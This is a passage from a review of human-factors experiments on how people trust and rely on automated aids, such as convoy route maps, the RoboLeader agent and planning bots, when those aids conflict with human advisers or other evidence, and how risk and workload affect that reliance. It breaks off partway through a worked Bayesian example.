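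Trust in one source also doesn't determine which of two sources a person will follow. The students rated the officer and the map separately, so a student could rate the officer highly and the map even higher. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer slightly more and the map no less. Such a small difference would probably change the decisions only of students who were already nearly undecided.

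Testing whether danger itself changes the balance would require raising the danger without changing the map's evidence, and recording each person's trust and choices over several decisions. Neither group did all of this. Lyons and Stokes varied the danger but probably changed the map with it, and Pearson and colleagues kept both constant.

### The route that neither source supports

*Leading the Convoy* compares the 126 students with 29 members of US special operations forces who were taking an education programme at an army base and whose average age was 38. A significantly higher proportion of the soldiers than of the students chose the third route (*p* = .011). The students were somewhat more likely to take the map's route (*p* = .11) and about equally likely to take the officer's (*p* = .7), so the additional soldiers who chose the third route seem mostly to have done so instead of taking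 the map's.

The soldiers also perceived less risk than the students (an average rating of 3.1 compared with 4.5) and reported a lower workload (32 compared with 46). Both gaps are about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. The groups also differed in age, training and experience of danger, any of which could account for their choices, so the comparison doesn't establish that people who feel safer rely less on outside sources. The size of the difference is also uncertain because there were only 29 soldiers. The chi-square for the overall test is misprinted as .028, which would mean that the groups chose almost identically. That number is probably the *p* value, which would correspond to a chi-square of about 7.2.

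*Leading the Convoy* treats choosing the third route as reliance on one's own reasoning. That may be right for some of the soldiers, who might have seen the value of a wide street or a good place to turn round when a student would not. They may also have doubted that the road with the fewest past bombs was the safest, since bombers change where they attack. But a person can also choose the third route because they take both sources seriously.

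Suppose the map suggests a 20% chance that the next attack will be on its own best route, 30% on the third route and 50% on the officer's. The officer warns that the attack will come on the map's best route. He names the right road 60% of the time, and when he is wrong he is equally likely to name either of the others. Bayes' rule then gives these chances:

| Route | Chance of attack from the map alone | Chance of attack after the officer's warning |
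|---|---|---|
| Map's best route | 20% | 43% |
| Third route | 30% | 21% |
| Officer's route | 50% | 36% |

The third route is now clearly the safest, because it is second best on the map and the officer did not warn against it. The map is strong evidence against the officer's route, and the officer's warning is strong evidence against the map's route. Without that warning, if the officer only recommended his own route and gave no view on the other two, the map's route would remain safer than the third.

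This makes it hard to score a choice of the third route in any of these experiments. A participant who takes it may have ignored both sources, combined them well or clicked at random. Asking participants to estimate the danger on each road before they choose would help separate these cases. Someone who has combined the sources should rate the officer's route as safer after hearing his advice, even if they then choose the third.

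### A more expressive or more expert adviser

The original plan to vary how the adviser spoke led to a later Convoy Leader experiment, published in 2019, that tested whether emotion makes people follow him. In it, 56 participants made choices in three scenarios with different levels of risk. Some had an emotionally expressive adviser and others a stoic one. Participants followed the expressive adviser more often, particularly at high risk. Overall, they trusted the automated tool more than the adviser, and the gap was wider when the adviser was stoic.

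Comparing the two advisers avoids much of the problem with the map. If both groups saw the same three maps, the attacks on the map cannot explain a difference between the groups at high risk. It is less clear why the difference grew with the risk. Danger may make people more responsive to emotion, or the high-risk map may have made the routes more evenly matched, so that a persuasive delivery could decide more of the choices.

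The researchers recommend using expressive advisers when the automated system has certainly failed. In that case, an adviser who gets people to abandon the system could save lives. When it is unclear which source has failed, an expressive adviser could do harm, since he can speak with feeling and still be wrong. A commander who follows him because of his manner relies on him more without having learned anything about his accuracy.

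Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019), in *Who's the real expert here?*, had participants choose a convoy route with help from a human adviser and an automated one. Descriptions of the advisers varied their apparent expertise, or "pedigree". Participants tended to trust the human more, even when the automated adviser seemed similarly expert. They trusted the automated adviser more only when its pedigree was far greater.

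This experiment compares a person with an automated decision aid more directly than the earlier ones, because participants read about the expertise of both sources. Its result also differs from the experiment on emotion, where participants trusted the automated tool more. The 2016 trust scores were higher for the human officer than for the map, at roughly 3.4 and 2.8 out of 5 per question, although the questions about the two were different. People may have no general preference for human or automated advice in this task. Their trust in each source could depend on how the experimenter describes it and how the adviser comes across.

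Trust attitudes strongly predicted reliance in the pedigree experiment. This is compatible with the 2016 results, since Pearson and colleagues tested whether perceived risk and workload predicted the students' choices but did not report whether trust did. The number of decisions may also matter. In one version of the pedigree task, 200 participants each made eight route decisions, and the two in which the advisers disagreed could show whom a participant followed, whereas each student in 2016 made only one decision.

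## Other experiments in which an aid conflicts with a second source

Convoy Leader shows which source people follow when a map and an adviser disagree. It cannot show how often they choose correctly, because the experimenters never defined a correct route that took both sources into account. Some other experiments do have a correct answer, so researchers can count how often people follow an aid when it is wrong and how often they refuse it when it is right.

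### Overruling a convoy agent

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments from the US Army Research Laboratory that come closest to the case of a commander with a map and an algorithm. In both, participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles on a route planned in advance. Icons on a map marked possible hazards, such as a bomb, a sniper or dense fog. A commander sent messages identifying which hazards were real and which had cleared. As the convoy approached a marked area, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended an alternative route, which the participant accepted or refused.

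The conflict was between the agent's recommendation and what participants could work out from the map and the commander's messages. Participants could tell which was right, because they had enough information to route the convoy without the agent. The map's icons marked hazards that might currently be present, unlike those on a historical map. The commander reported facts but did not recommend a route, so he was not a human adviser.

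RoboLeader made 18 recommendations over three half-hour missions, and six were wrong. Participants also watched camera feeds for enemies and answered questions from command, and a message arrived about every 30 seconds. The simulation paused while they decided on a route, so they had time to think, but they could easily have missed an earlier message. Participants faced no real danger. They earned course credit or 15 dollars an hour, and the researchers dismissed five people for falling asleep.

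Each experiment had 60 participants, with an average age of about 21, split into three groups of 20. The first group saw only the recommendation. The second also saw the reason for it, such as a potential bomb. The third saw the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the report.

The main difference between the experiments was the map, which showed hazards only on the planned route in the first experiment and on the alternative route as well in the second. In the second, the agent's reasons listed every hazard with a high, medium or low weight. Earlier work with RoboLeader had left it unclear whether people accepted bad recommendations because they had stopped checking or because they knew too little to overrule the agent, and varying the information on the map was a way to find out.

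The table gives the average for each group.

| Hazards shown on the map | Agent's message | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | Right recommendations refused (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Trust in the agent (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route only | Recommendation | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 58.6 |
| Planned route only | With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 54.4 |
| Planned route only | With reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 61.6 |
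| Both routes | Recommendation | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 | 51.0 |
| Both routes | With reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 | 51.8 |
| Both routes | With reasons and age of reports | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 | 52.0 |

### Why the agent's reason helped

In the first experiment, participants who saw only the recommendation accepted more than half of the wrong ones, while those who also saw the reason accepted about a fifth. Those who saw the reason refused correct recommendations only slightly more often, and the difference was not statistically significant, so they were not simply more suspicious of the agent. They also made more correct decisions overall, though this result was borderline (*p* = .053).

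Wright and colleagues suggest that the reason gave people the confidence to overrule the agent. It probably also helped them know what to check. A participant who reads that the agent recommends a new route to avoid a potential bomb can look for the commander's message about that bomb. If the commander has reported that the road is clear, the recommendation is no longer justified. A participant who sees only "change route" has to remember which icons and messages matter while also watching the cameras.

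Adding the age of the report undid much of the benefit. Participants who saw it accepted an average of 2.65 of the six wrong recommendations, significantly more than those who saw the reason alone. Nobody had told them how to use this information, and the researchers think its ambiguity led them to defer to the agent. For example, a report of a sniper four hours ago could mean that he has left or that he has had time to find a good position.

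The workload measures don't support the researchers' expectation that too much information would overload people. Overall workload did not rise, and participants who saw the age of the report said they felt less time pressure and less frustration than those who saw only the reason. They also answered questions about their surroundings better, so they may have paid more attention to the cameras and less to the route. The extra information did not confuse everyone in this group, which included six of the twelve people who made all 18 decisions correctly in the first experiment. Instructions on how to treat an old report might have helped the rest of the group.

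In the first experiment, trust was lowest in the group that used the agent best, so a designer who judged the messages by trust ratings alone would have rejected the best one. Participants who saw only the recommendation refused an average of 3.6 recommendations, while those who also saw the reason refused 6.0, the number that were wrong. In the second experiment, participants refused between 7.6 and 8.9 on average, and their trust was lower still. The agent was equally reliable throughout, so the differences in trust probably reflect how many mistakes participants thought they had found.

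### Was it complacent to accept?

Wright and colleagues count every acceptance of a wrong recommendation as complacent behaviour in the form of automation bias. This is doubtful in the first experiment, because the researchers had told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the planned one. Accepting a wrong recommendation therefore changed the route unnecessarily but added no danger, while refusing a right one sent the convoy into a real hazard.

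A participant who cared only about the convoy's safety could reasonably have accepted all 18 recommendations, and the researchers would have given that person the worst possible score for complacency. Eight people accepted all six wrong recommendations, and six of the eight had seen no reasons. Some may have stopped reading the commander's messages, and others may have read them and preferred to be careful, but the number of acceptances cannot distinguish between these two groups.

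The researchers used an eye tracker to estimate workload. Such recordings could also distinguish participants who looked at the commander's message before accepting the aid's recommendation from those who accepted it without looking.

Participants who saw no reasons for the recommendations could tell right ones from wrong ones to some extent. They refused 46% of the wrong recommendations and 7% of the right ones, whereas people who were guessing would have refused both equally often. The report nevertheless describes these participants as performing no better than chance on the wrong recommendations, because half of them accepted more than three of the six.

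### What changed with information about both routes

People seemed less complacent when the map showed hazards on both routes. Among those who saw no reasons, wrong acceptances fell from 3.25 to 1.00. This supports the idea that people in the first experiment often accepted the agent's advice because they had too little information to overrule it.

However, the same participants refused far more of the correct recommendations, 3.75 instead of 0.85. They made slightly fewer correct decisions in total than in the first experiment, though the difference was not significant. The alternative had looked empty on the map in the first experiment, but now it had hazards of its own, which may have made people reluctant to leave the planned route even when they should have.

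The extra data may have helped people detect bad advice, or it may only have made them use the agent less. A measure from signal detection theory called *d′* can separate these effects. It is zero for someone who refuses right and wrong recommendations equally often, and it rises as the person gets better at telling them apart. In the theory's standard model, *d′* does not change when someone becomes more willing to refuse every recommendation. The values in the table are approximate because they are calculated from group averages.

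| Agent's message | Recommendations accepted, planned route only | Recommendations accepted, both routes | *d′*, planned route only | *d′*, both routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 80% | 51% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| With reason | 67% | 51% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| With reason and age of report | 77% | 58% | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Without reasons, the extra data mostly made people refuse more recommendations, good and bad alike, and barely changed how well they told the two apart. Two-thirds of the recommendations were right, so a perfect participant would have accepted 67%. People with hazards on one route accepted too many, and people with hazards on both accepted too few.

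When participants could see both routes, they were worse at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones if the recommendations came with reasons. Their correct decisions fell significantly, from 15.7 to 13.3. Accepting every recommendation without looking at the map would have produced 12 correct decisions, only slightly fewer.

This doesn't prove that the extra data caused the difference, because the two experiments used different participants and the second task was harder. Participants in the first experiment mainly had to find out whether a hazard was real, while those in the second had to weigh several hazards on one road against several on another. A fairer test would give everyone the same decisions and show the data about the alternative to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

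The mistakes in the second experiment look more like failed attempts to combine the information than like blind acceptance. Participants who saw reasons without ages averaged 15.2 seconds on wrong decisions and 12.0 on correct ones. People with a smaller working memory, the ability to hold several items in mind at once, also accepted more wrong recommendations. An aid that clearly compared the two roads might help these people more than a warning not to trust it too much.

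The value of the extra data to commanders depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. When the aid gave no reasons, participants who saw both routes accepted 2.25 fewer wrong recommendations but refused 2.9 more right ones. Showing both routes is therefore worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does at least 1.3 times as much harm as refusing a right one. That could be true if the aid's mistakes lead convoys into ambushes, but not if they only cause detours.

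Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, the dissertation behind these experiments, also concludes that more information about the routes led to more refusals, whatever reasoning the agent showed. Overall, Wright judges the extra information more favourably, saying it can offset some of the harm from giving people too little or too much reasoning. This holds for wrong acceptances but leaves out the rise in wrong refusals.

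In the second experiment, people who scored higher on a scale of complacency towards automation trusted the agent less, refused more of its right recommendations and made fewer correct decisions. In the experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, by contrast, high scorers had caught more of the automation's failures. The second experiment's puzzling results may come from its scoring. Wright and colleagues describe a scale on which 1 means "strongly agree" and 5 means "strongly disagree". If most of its statements praise automation, and the researchers added up the answers as described, the people who trusted automation least would have the highest totals, and the two experiments would agree.

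More information can also lead people to focus on the wrong details. Wright, Boyce and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*, had participants choose routes for a team of soldiers with limited energy, and in a second experiment for a team that also had a robot with limited fuel and battery power. The sources did not contradict each other. In the version with the most information, participants disagreed about which source was most useful, and many preferred sources that were unsuitable for completing the mission. This version also included predictions. Among participants in the second experiment who had predictions, those who failed the mission took longer to decide than those who succeeded.

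### Correcting a recommended plan

RoboLeader's recommendations needed only a yes or no, but many planning aids produce a whole plan that the operator can change in part. *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, 2022) reports a study of such an aid with 247 people recruited online. Each person assigned delivery trucks to regions to earn the most revenue. In four scenarios, a simulated "bot" proposed an assignment worth 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible total, and the participant could revise it.

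The bot's plan conflicted with a map of destinations and a table of revenues. Participants could find out which was right because the data were complete and the researchers designed the errors so that a careful novice could detect them. Participants also had no time limit.

People did significantly better with the perfect bot than with any of the others, and they trusted it more than the worst one. Frame and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the bot's plan, meaning they started from its values and did not adjust them enough. On this account, distrusting the bot did not protect people from its mistakes.

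That may be right, but the study doesn't report how well people did without a bot. Anyone who accepts a perfect plan gets a perfect score, so performance should drop when the plan has errors, even if nobody anchors on them. To show anchoring, the researchers would need a group that planned the same deliveries from scratch. If that group had earned 65% of the possible revenue and people with the 80% bot had earned 75%, the bot would have helped.

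For the same reason, the experiment does not show that designers should make an aid perfect or nearly perfect before anyone relies on it, as the researchers recommend. Still, the participants were not very good at correcting plans. Their average performance ranged from 72.5% to 76.9% across the four scenarios. If the four levels of accuracy were equally common, and the researchers scored people and bots in the same way, a participant who accepted every plan unchanged would have scored 70%.

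People trusted the more accurate bots only slightly more, though Frame and colleagues conclude that they calibrated their trust successfully. Within a scenario, the bot's accuracy explained between 1.5% and 6.5% of the differences in trust, which is low resolution in Lee and See's terms. Its effect on people's own performance was also small, at 3.4% and 3.9% in the first two scenarios, and was not significant in the last two. By then people trusted the bots less in general and may have been relying on the data more.

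People who said they were familiar with route planning or with algorithms trusted the bots more and performed worse. The participants were online workers describing themselves, so their answers may measure confidence more than skill, and the results provide little evidence about professional dispatchers or soldiers.

Before the task, participants received either no explanation of the algorithm or one of three kinds: a written description, a flowchart, or worked tables with notes. They found the flowchart hardest to understand. The researchers report which explanation people preferred, but not whether any of them helped people find errors. These explanations may not help as much as RoboLeader's reasons did. A reason such as "potential bomb on the planned route" identifies what the operator should check in today's plan, which a general account of how an algorithm works doesn't do.

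An operator may also have to choose between an aid's plan and their own. De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) studied this choice in *The effects of errors on system trust, self-confidence, and the allocation of control* by varying how often the automation and the participants made errors when planning routes. Participants had to judge both sources by their past results. More automation errors reduced trust in the system, and more manual errors reduced self-confidence by a smaller amount. The gap between trust and self-confidence predicted how often people later handed the task to the automation. The results also suggested that people favoured their own ability from the start.

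This suggests another explanation for the refusals in RoboLeader's second experiment. Information about both routes may have made participants more confident in their own judgment without making it much better. The RoboLeader experiments did not measure self-confidence, so their results cannot show whether this happened.

### Pilots choosing between a human and a drone

Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, gave French military pilots two conflicting sources and no way to check either. The pilots took part in a simulated close air support mission, in which an aircraft attacks enemies on the ground near friendly troops. A human controller on the ground and an autonomous AI drone each supplied an aerial image of the target. The two images showed different places, but both matched the target's description.

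Each source came with a stated reliability of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Participants saw every combination of reliabilities four times, making 64 decisions with five seconds for each. The researchers had chosen pairs in which people were equally likely to pick either image, so the images gave no useful clue. Participants could know only which source was more likely to be right.

When two sources disagree and there is no other information, the best policy is to follow the more reliable one. Suppose exactly one image shows the target and the sources make errors independently. If one source is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, the more reliable source is right in 79% of their disagreements. That share is 70% when the sources are right 70% and 50% of the time, and 97% when they are right 90% and 20% of the time.

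The 37 student pilots and 37 operational aircrew mostly did this, but they did it more often when the more reliable source was human:

| More reliable source | Student pilots who followed it | Operational aircrew who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Human controller | 76% of choices | 89% of choices |
| AI drone | 63% of choices | 72% of choices |

When the two sources were equally reliable, the operational aircrew chose the human 71% of the time. This preference was about the same whether both sources were right 20% or 90% of the time. The students also preferred the human, but less strongly.

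When the human and the AI are equally reliable, preferring the human does not reduce accuracy, but following a less reliable source does. The operational aircrew followed the less reliable source in 11% of cases when the human was more reliable and in 28% when the AI was. For students, the figures were 24% and 37%.

People also followed a more reliable AI drone more often when the gap in reliability was larger, but the size of the gap made little difference when the human controller was more reliable. The AI apparently had to be clearly more reliable before people would choose it over the controller, whereas the controller had to be only slightly more reliable.

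Some participants may have chosen the less reliable source for reasons unrelated to whether it was a human or a machine. The instructions asked them to choose the image they thought showed the target, so anyone who studied the pictures and ignored the percentages would have chosen each source about half the time. Participants also had only five seconds to take in a description, two percentages and two images. Ignoring the percentages and running out of time would both pull the results towards 50%, and the students' results are closer to 50%.

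The operational aircrew made better use of the stated reliabilities than the students did, and they also had a stronger preference for the human when the reliabilities were equal. Marchand and colleagues had predicted the opposite preference. Lyons and Stokes's participants came from an air base and averaged 36 years old, much older than Pearson and colleagues' students. Marchand and colleagues thought that older and more experienced people might be more inclined to follow automation, which would help to explain why those two convoy experiments had different results.

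The French results count against that explanation, although the pilots' alternative to the human was an AI that made a recommendation, not a map. The more experienced aircrew in the French study were also older. The operational aircrew were 38 on average and had flown real missions of this kind, so they would have known the controller's job, whereas the AI drone belonged to a future combat system. The operational aircrew's preference may reflect familiarity with ground controllers more than any view about machines in general.

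The researchers treat a preference for the drone as a form of automation bias. The term usually implies a failure to check available information, but they use it more broadly, since the pilots had nothing to check. This experiment measures which source people favour, while RoboLeader comes closer to measuring whether people use the available evidence.

The French pilots also had no way to check the percentages, since they moved straight on to the next pair of images after each choice. Marchand and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with two aids, in which Merritt and colleagues let participants learn how reliable each source was through repeated use. Participants favoured the automation at first and moved towards the human as they gained experience. A preference seen in a first encounter may therefore not last through a long deployment with the same aid and adviser.

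## Experiments that raise the danger or the cost of error

In the RoboLeader and French pilot experiments, everyone faced the same stakes, so the results cannot show whether danger changes how people use an aid. A few other experiments have raised the stakes for some participants or on some trials. In several of them, people relied on the aid less, checked it more or took over some of its work when the stakes were higher. Their trust ratings often did not change to match.

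Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *How Can I Trust You?*, an article on automated driving, takes this definition from an international safety standard. Experimenters can raise either the likelihood or the severity. Adding attacks to a map, as Lyons and Stokes probably did, makes harm seem more likely but can also change the evidence. A larger fine or a longer fall makes harm more severe without changing the evidence.

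### Imagined harm

The simplest way to raise the stakes is to describe a more dangerous scenario to participants. Perkins and colleagues (2010) did this in a route-planning task by varying the driving hazards on the route. An automated planner helped participants decide, and no human adviser gave conflicting advice. Participants relied on the planner less when the risk was high.

In both this experiment and Lyons and Stokes's, people moved away from the source that told them what to do. In Lyons and Stokes's task, Convoy Leader, that source was the human adviser, so their participants' supposed move towards automation at high risk may not contradict this result. Danger may make people warier of any recommendation they cannot inspect, human or automated. Perkins and colleagues' participants may instead have doubted that the planner had allowed for the hazards, in which case the story also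 changed how reliable the planner seemed.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) reported much more troubling results in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants flew a simulated drone over 12 sites and had to kill enemies without harming civilians. At each site they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

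The robot's advice conflicted with the participant's own memory half the time, whether or not the participant was right. Participants did not know that the advice was random, and they never learned whether their choices were correct.

| Measure | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First judgements that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| First judgements reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
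| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first judgement when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final judgements that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students followed a life-sized robot in the room about as readily as a projected one. Online, participants reversed 68% of their judgements when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

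Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. They suggest that the students might have realised the robot was faulty, since it told them it could make mistakes and then disagreed with them half the time. But 12 trials are too few to tell. A robot as accurate as the students, with independent errors, would agree with them at only about 60% of the sites, and about a third of the time it would agree at six or fewer of the 12.

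Participants were also unsure of their first judgements, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task as 3.8 out of 5 and their own as 2.9. Switching made sense if those ratings were right, but participants were wrong to rate the robot so highly when they had never seen its accuracy tested.

Participants may have had some sense of when to resist the robot. If the students' first judgements were equally accurate whether or not the robot later disagreed, the percentages imply that they reversed about 53% of their correct judgements and 72% of their wrong ones. The same calculation for the online group gives 70% and 62%, which conflicts with the researchers' finding that people in both experiments were less likely to reverse a correct judgement. The online figures could fit that finding only if the group's first judgements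 were correct more than 75% of the time on the trials where the robot disagreed.

Everyone heard the same story, with no low-stakes version for comparison, so these experiments do not test whether danger makes people follow advice more or less often. Participants said they took the task seriously, and the online experiment excluded those who did not. The results show that people will often follow worthless advice even when they are imagining the deaths of children.

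### Money and time

Experimenters can give participants something real to lose by putting money at stake. In *The Influence of Risky Conditions in Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Satterfield and colleagues (2017) had participants protect an area from enemies alongside an autonomous teammate, and varied how much money the participants could lose. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

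Each of the 30 participants received $50 and then played a seven-minute air-defence game. Those in the low-risk group would lose $10 if they scored below a set standard, and those in the high-risk group would lose $40. The participant and the teammate each controlled four drones and guarded separate zones. Participants could also destroy enemies in the teammate's zone, and Shaw treats frequent intervention as a sign of low trust. Participants had to decide whether to let the teammate guard its zone alone, but they received no conflicting recommendations.

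The high-risk group intervened more, and fewer enemies reached the no-fly zone, but the group did not score significantly higher. Shaw concludes that people may rely on automation too little when the stakes are high and give themselves unnecessary work.

The scoring rules suggest a more favourable interpretation. A team earned 50 points if the teammate destroyed a red enemy in the teammate's zone, but only 30 if the participant destroyed it there. It lost 30 points if the enemy got through. Intervening therefore lost the team 20 points if the teammate would have succeeded and gained it 60 if the teammate would have failed. If interventions always worked and did not leave the participant's own zone exposed, they were worthwhile only when the teammate had more than a 25% chance of failing. The threshold was the same for orange enemies, which were worth half as much.

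Participants who intervened more often than this could stop more enemies without scoring more points. That may be inefficient in the game, but a commander defending an outpost would care more about how many enemies got through.

The 25% threshold is the same whether the participant stands to lose $10 or $40. But the larger loss gives people more reason to make an effort, including watching a second zone. Some of the extra interventions may therefore have come from people working harder, without any change in their opinion of the teammate.

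Satterfield and colleagues found only partial support for their prediction that trust would fall as risk rose, and the results for behaviour and for ratings differed. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences in ratings of about one standard deviation or more.

Other experiments have put participants' time at risk. Chancey and colleagues (2017) told one group, but not another, that poor performance would extend the session without extra pay. The automation varied in its reliability and in the kind of errors it made. Differences in trust helped explain how these variations affected whether people complied with the automation in the high-risk group, but not in the low-risk group.

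Higher stakes may strengthen the link between trust and reliance without raising or lowering reliance for everyone. Someone who distrusts an aid may follow it anyway when nothing is at stake, but the risk of a serious mistake gives that person a reason to act on the distrust. Someone who trusts the aid could keep following it. Danger would then reduce reliance on a distrusted aid more than on a trusted one.

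The evidence for this is suggestive at best. A link that is statistically significant in one group but not in another may be about equally strong in both. In experiments that did not vary the risk, Bustamante (2009) and Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) also found that trust did not explain how an aid's errors affected behaviour. But Wiczorek and Manzey paid participants according to their performance, so they had something to lose.

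### Danger that people can feel

Risking a small fine is very different from facing a bomb. *A New Experimental Paradigm to Manipulate Risk in Human-Automation Research* (Hoesterey and Onnasch, 2022) presents a safer way to make people feel physically at risk. Participants work in virtual reality, either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground, and can fall if they make a mistake.

In a later experiment using this method, 65 people worked from a small capsule beside a tall mast. On each trial, they had to walk across a ramp to reset a frozen "information cloud". Six atmospheric conditions could damage the ramp, and each required a different protective coating. A participant who chose the wrong coating saw and heard the ramp crack. If they didn't get back to the capsule in time, the ramp broke and they fell for 1.5 seconds before the scene turned white.

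Two kinds of aid helped participants choose the coating. One identified the exact condition and the coating's ingredients, so its 34 users could accept the answer without checking. The other narrowed six possible conditions to three, so its 31 users had to read the instruments to finish the diagnosis. Both aids were always right, so the instruments never contradicted them. Participants knew only that their aid was very reliable and that they should always check it.

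Each person completed 16 trials at each height. They rated the high ramp as much riskier. Height accounted for 51% of the variation in their ratings once the other factors in the analysis were set aside (partial eta squared = 0.51), a very large effect. The sense of risk faded as the experiment went on, especially at 70 metres, but the high ramp still felt riskier at the end.

Participants whose aid gave a full diagnosis checked more of the necessary instrument readings at 70 metres than at half a metre, while the other group checked about the same number at both heights. The gap between the groups shrank from 0.94 standard deviations at half a metre to 0.69 at 70 metres. The interaction between height and type of aid was significant but modest (partial eta squared = 0.06).

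At the low height, people with the full diagnosis also checked less and less as the experiment went on. At 70 metres this decline was much weaker. Danger therefore seems to have prompted more checks overall and slowed the growth of complacency. Even at 70 metres, however, people with the full diagnosis checked significantly less than the others.

Height had no detectable effect on ratings of trust, although it changed what people did. The ratings also poorly predicted how people used the two aids. Early in the experiment, people with the full diagnosis gave their aid lower trust ratings than the other group gave theirs, yet they checked it less.

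The extra checks make sense even if participants thought the aid was no less accurate, because a fall from 70 metres would do more harm and reading another instrument took little time.

The analysis left out three people who never checked the aid at either height, despite being instructed to. Including them would have slightly reduced the average effect of height, because height made no difference to their checking. A safety officer would worry about these people most, since even a simulated 70-metre drop did not prompt them to check.

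*To (Dis)agree with Automation* (Onnasch, Hösterey and Fahrner, 2023) used the same two heights with automation that could carry out actions itself. For some participants it acted unless they vetoed it, and for others it acted only if they agreed. Participants monitored the automation significantly more at 70 metres, while whether it required a veto or agreement had no overall effect. Height therefore affects how much people check automation that can act, as well as aids that only give a diagnosis.

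Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke to simulate a fire. The robot directed people to an exit other than the way they had come in, so its guidance conflicted with the way out they already knew. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had just seen it make mistakes. In further small trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered.

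This experiment shows that a frightening situation doesn't always make people cautious about automation, but it cannot show that danger increased reliance on the robot, because everyone faced the alarm. People in the virtual capsule had instruments and time to consult them. People leaving a building that seems to be on fire have to act quickly, and they may assume that a robot giving directions has information they lack, such as where the fire is.

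### When people are also busy

Dangerous situations often bring more work. A commander whose convoy comes under attack has to listen to the radio, watch the vehicles and choose a road at the same time. If people follow an aid more in such conditions, it may be because they are too busy to do anything else.

Biros and colleagues (2004) varied participants' workload in a simulated military command task. People with a heavier workload used the automation more, even when they did not trust it much. The researchers did not vary the danger.

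Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, also did not vary the danger. They studied 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators did four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. They could hand any task to automation whenever they liked, and the system prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. They had no second adviser, so they chose between using the automation and doing the task themselves.

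Aviators who felt busier were more likely to accept a prompt. The average workload rating was 20.8 when they accepted one and 15.9 when they did not. When they handed over a task without a prompt, the type of task mattered more. They handed over resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in only 24.

The link between workload and accepting prompts is a correlation. Ranes and colleagues varied the sequence of easy and difficult periods and the automation's reliability (70% in some trials and 90% in others), but neither had a significant effect on how much the aviators used the automation. The aviators may have had too little time to notice the difference in reliability. Questionnaires about trust also did not predict use, although a moderate relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of 17.

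These results differ from those of Pearson and colleagues, whose students trusted the map less when they found the convoy task more demanding. The aviators could hand over a whole task with a click, whereas the students had to interpret the map themselves. Being busy may make people more willing to use automation that reduces their work and less willing to use automation that adds to it.

Of the three workload studies, only the one by Sato and colleagues (2020) also varied the consequences of error. They told some participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. This group felt considerably more at risk, but overall the threat had no significant effect on performance, attention or trust. The high-risk group trusted the aid slightly more only when workload was high. The aid supplied information but did not recommend a decision.

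That small rise in trust is the opposite of what Satterfield and colleagues predicted. People who are busy and have something to lose may come to value an aid because they need it. But the finding is based on what people said about the aid, and doesn't show that they followed it more or checked it less.

People in the virtual-reality experiment had plenty of spare attention. Their only other job was to respond when a voice called their number, and they got this right at least 95% of the time. Danger made them check the aid more, but checking was easy. A commander with four other jobs might feel the same urge to check but have no time. To separate the effects of danger and workload, experimenters would need to vary them independently and record both how often people check the aid and how much they trust it.

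### When more danger could mean more reliance

The effect of danger on checking could reverse if checking is itself dangerous, as it is for a convoy that has to stop to read its map. Suppose the aid is wrong 5% of the time, and stopping carries a 3% chance of an attack as damaging as following a wrong recommendation. Checking is then worthwhile if it would reveal the error. If more insurgents are nearby and the chance of an attack during the stop rises to 8%, the convoy should follow the aid without checking.

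Making each attack more harmful would not change either decision, because both losses would grow by the same proportion. A commander in a more dangerous town might therefore have good reason to check less, even though people on a high virtual ramp check more.

People's responses to an aid also depend on what it recommends. Holbrook and colleagues' participants were less likely to change a judgement from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. They were also less likely to go against a first judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy" when they decided whether to fire. The researchers had told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so withdrawing was not meant to be the safe choice. People still seem to have needed more persuading to kill than to hold back. In the first RoboLeader experiment, by contrast, accepting a recommendation was the safe choice.

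This could make danger appear to raise reliance in one experiment and lower it in another. Suppose, for example, that there is a 30% chance of an attack on the only road, and the convoy can either go or wait, with waiting causing a loss of 10. An aid that is right 85% of the time predicts either "attack" or "clear". By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack is about 71% after a prediction of "attack" and 7% after "clear". The commander should wait whenever the expected loss from going is greater than 10.

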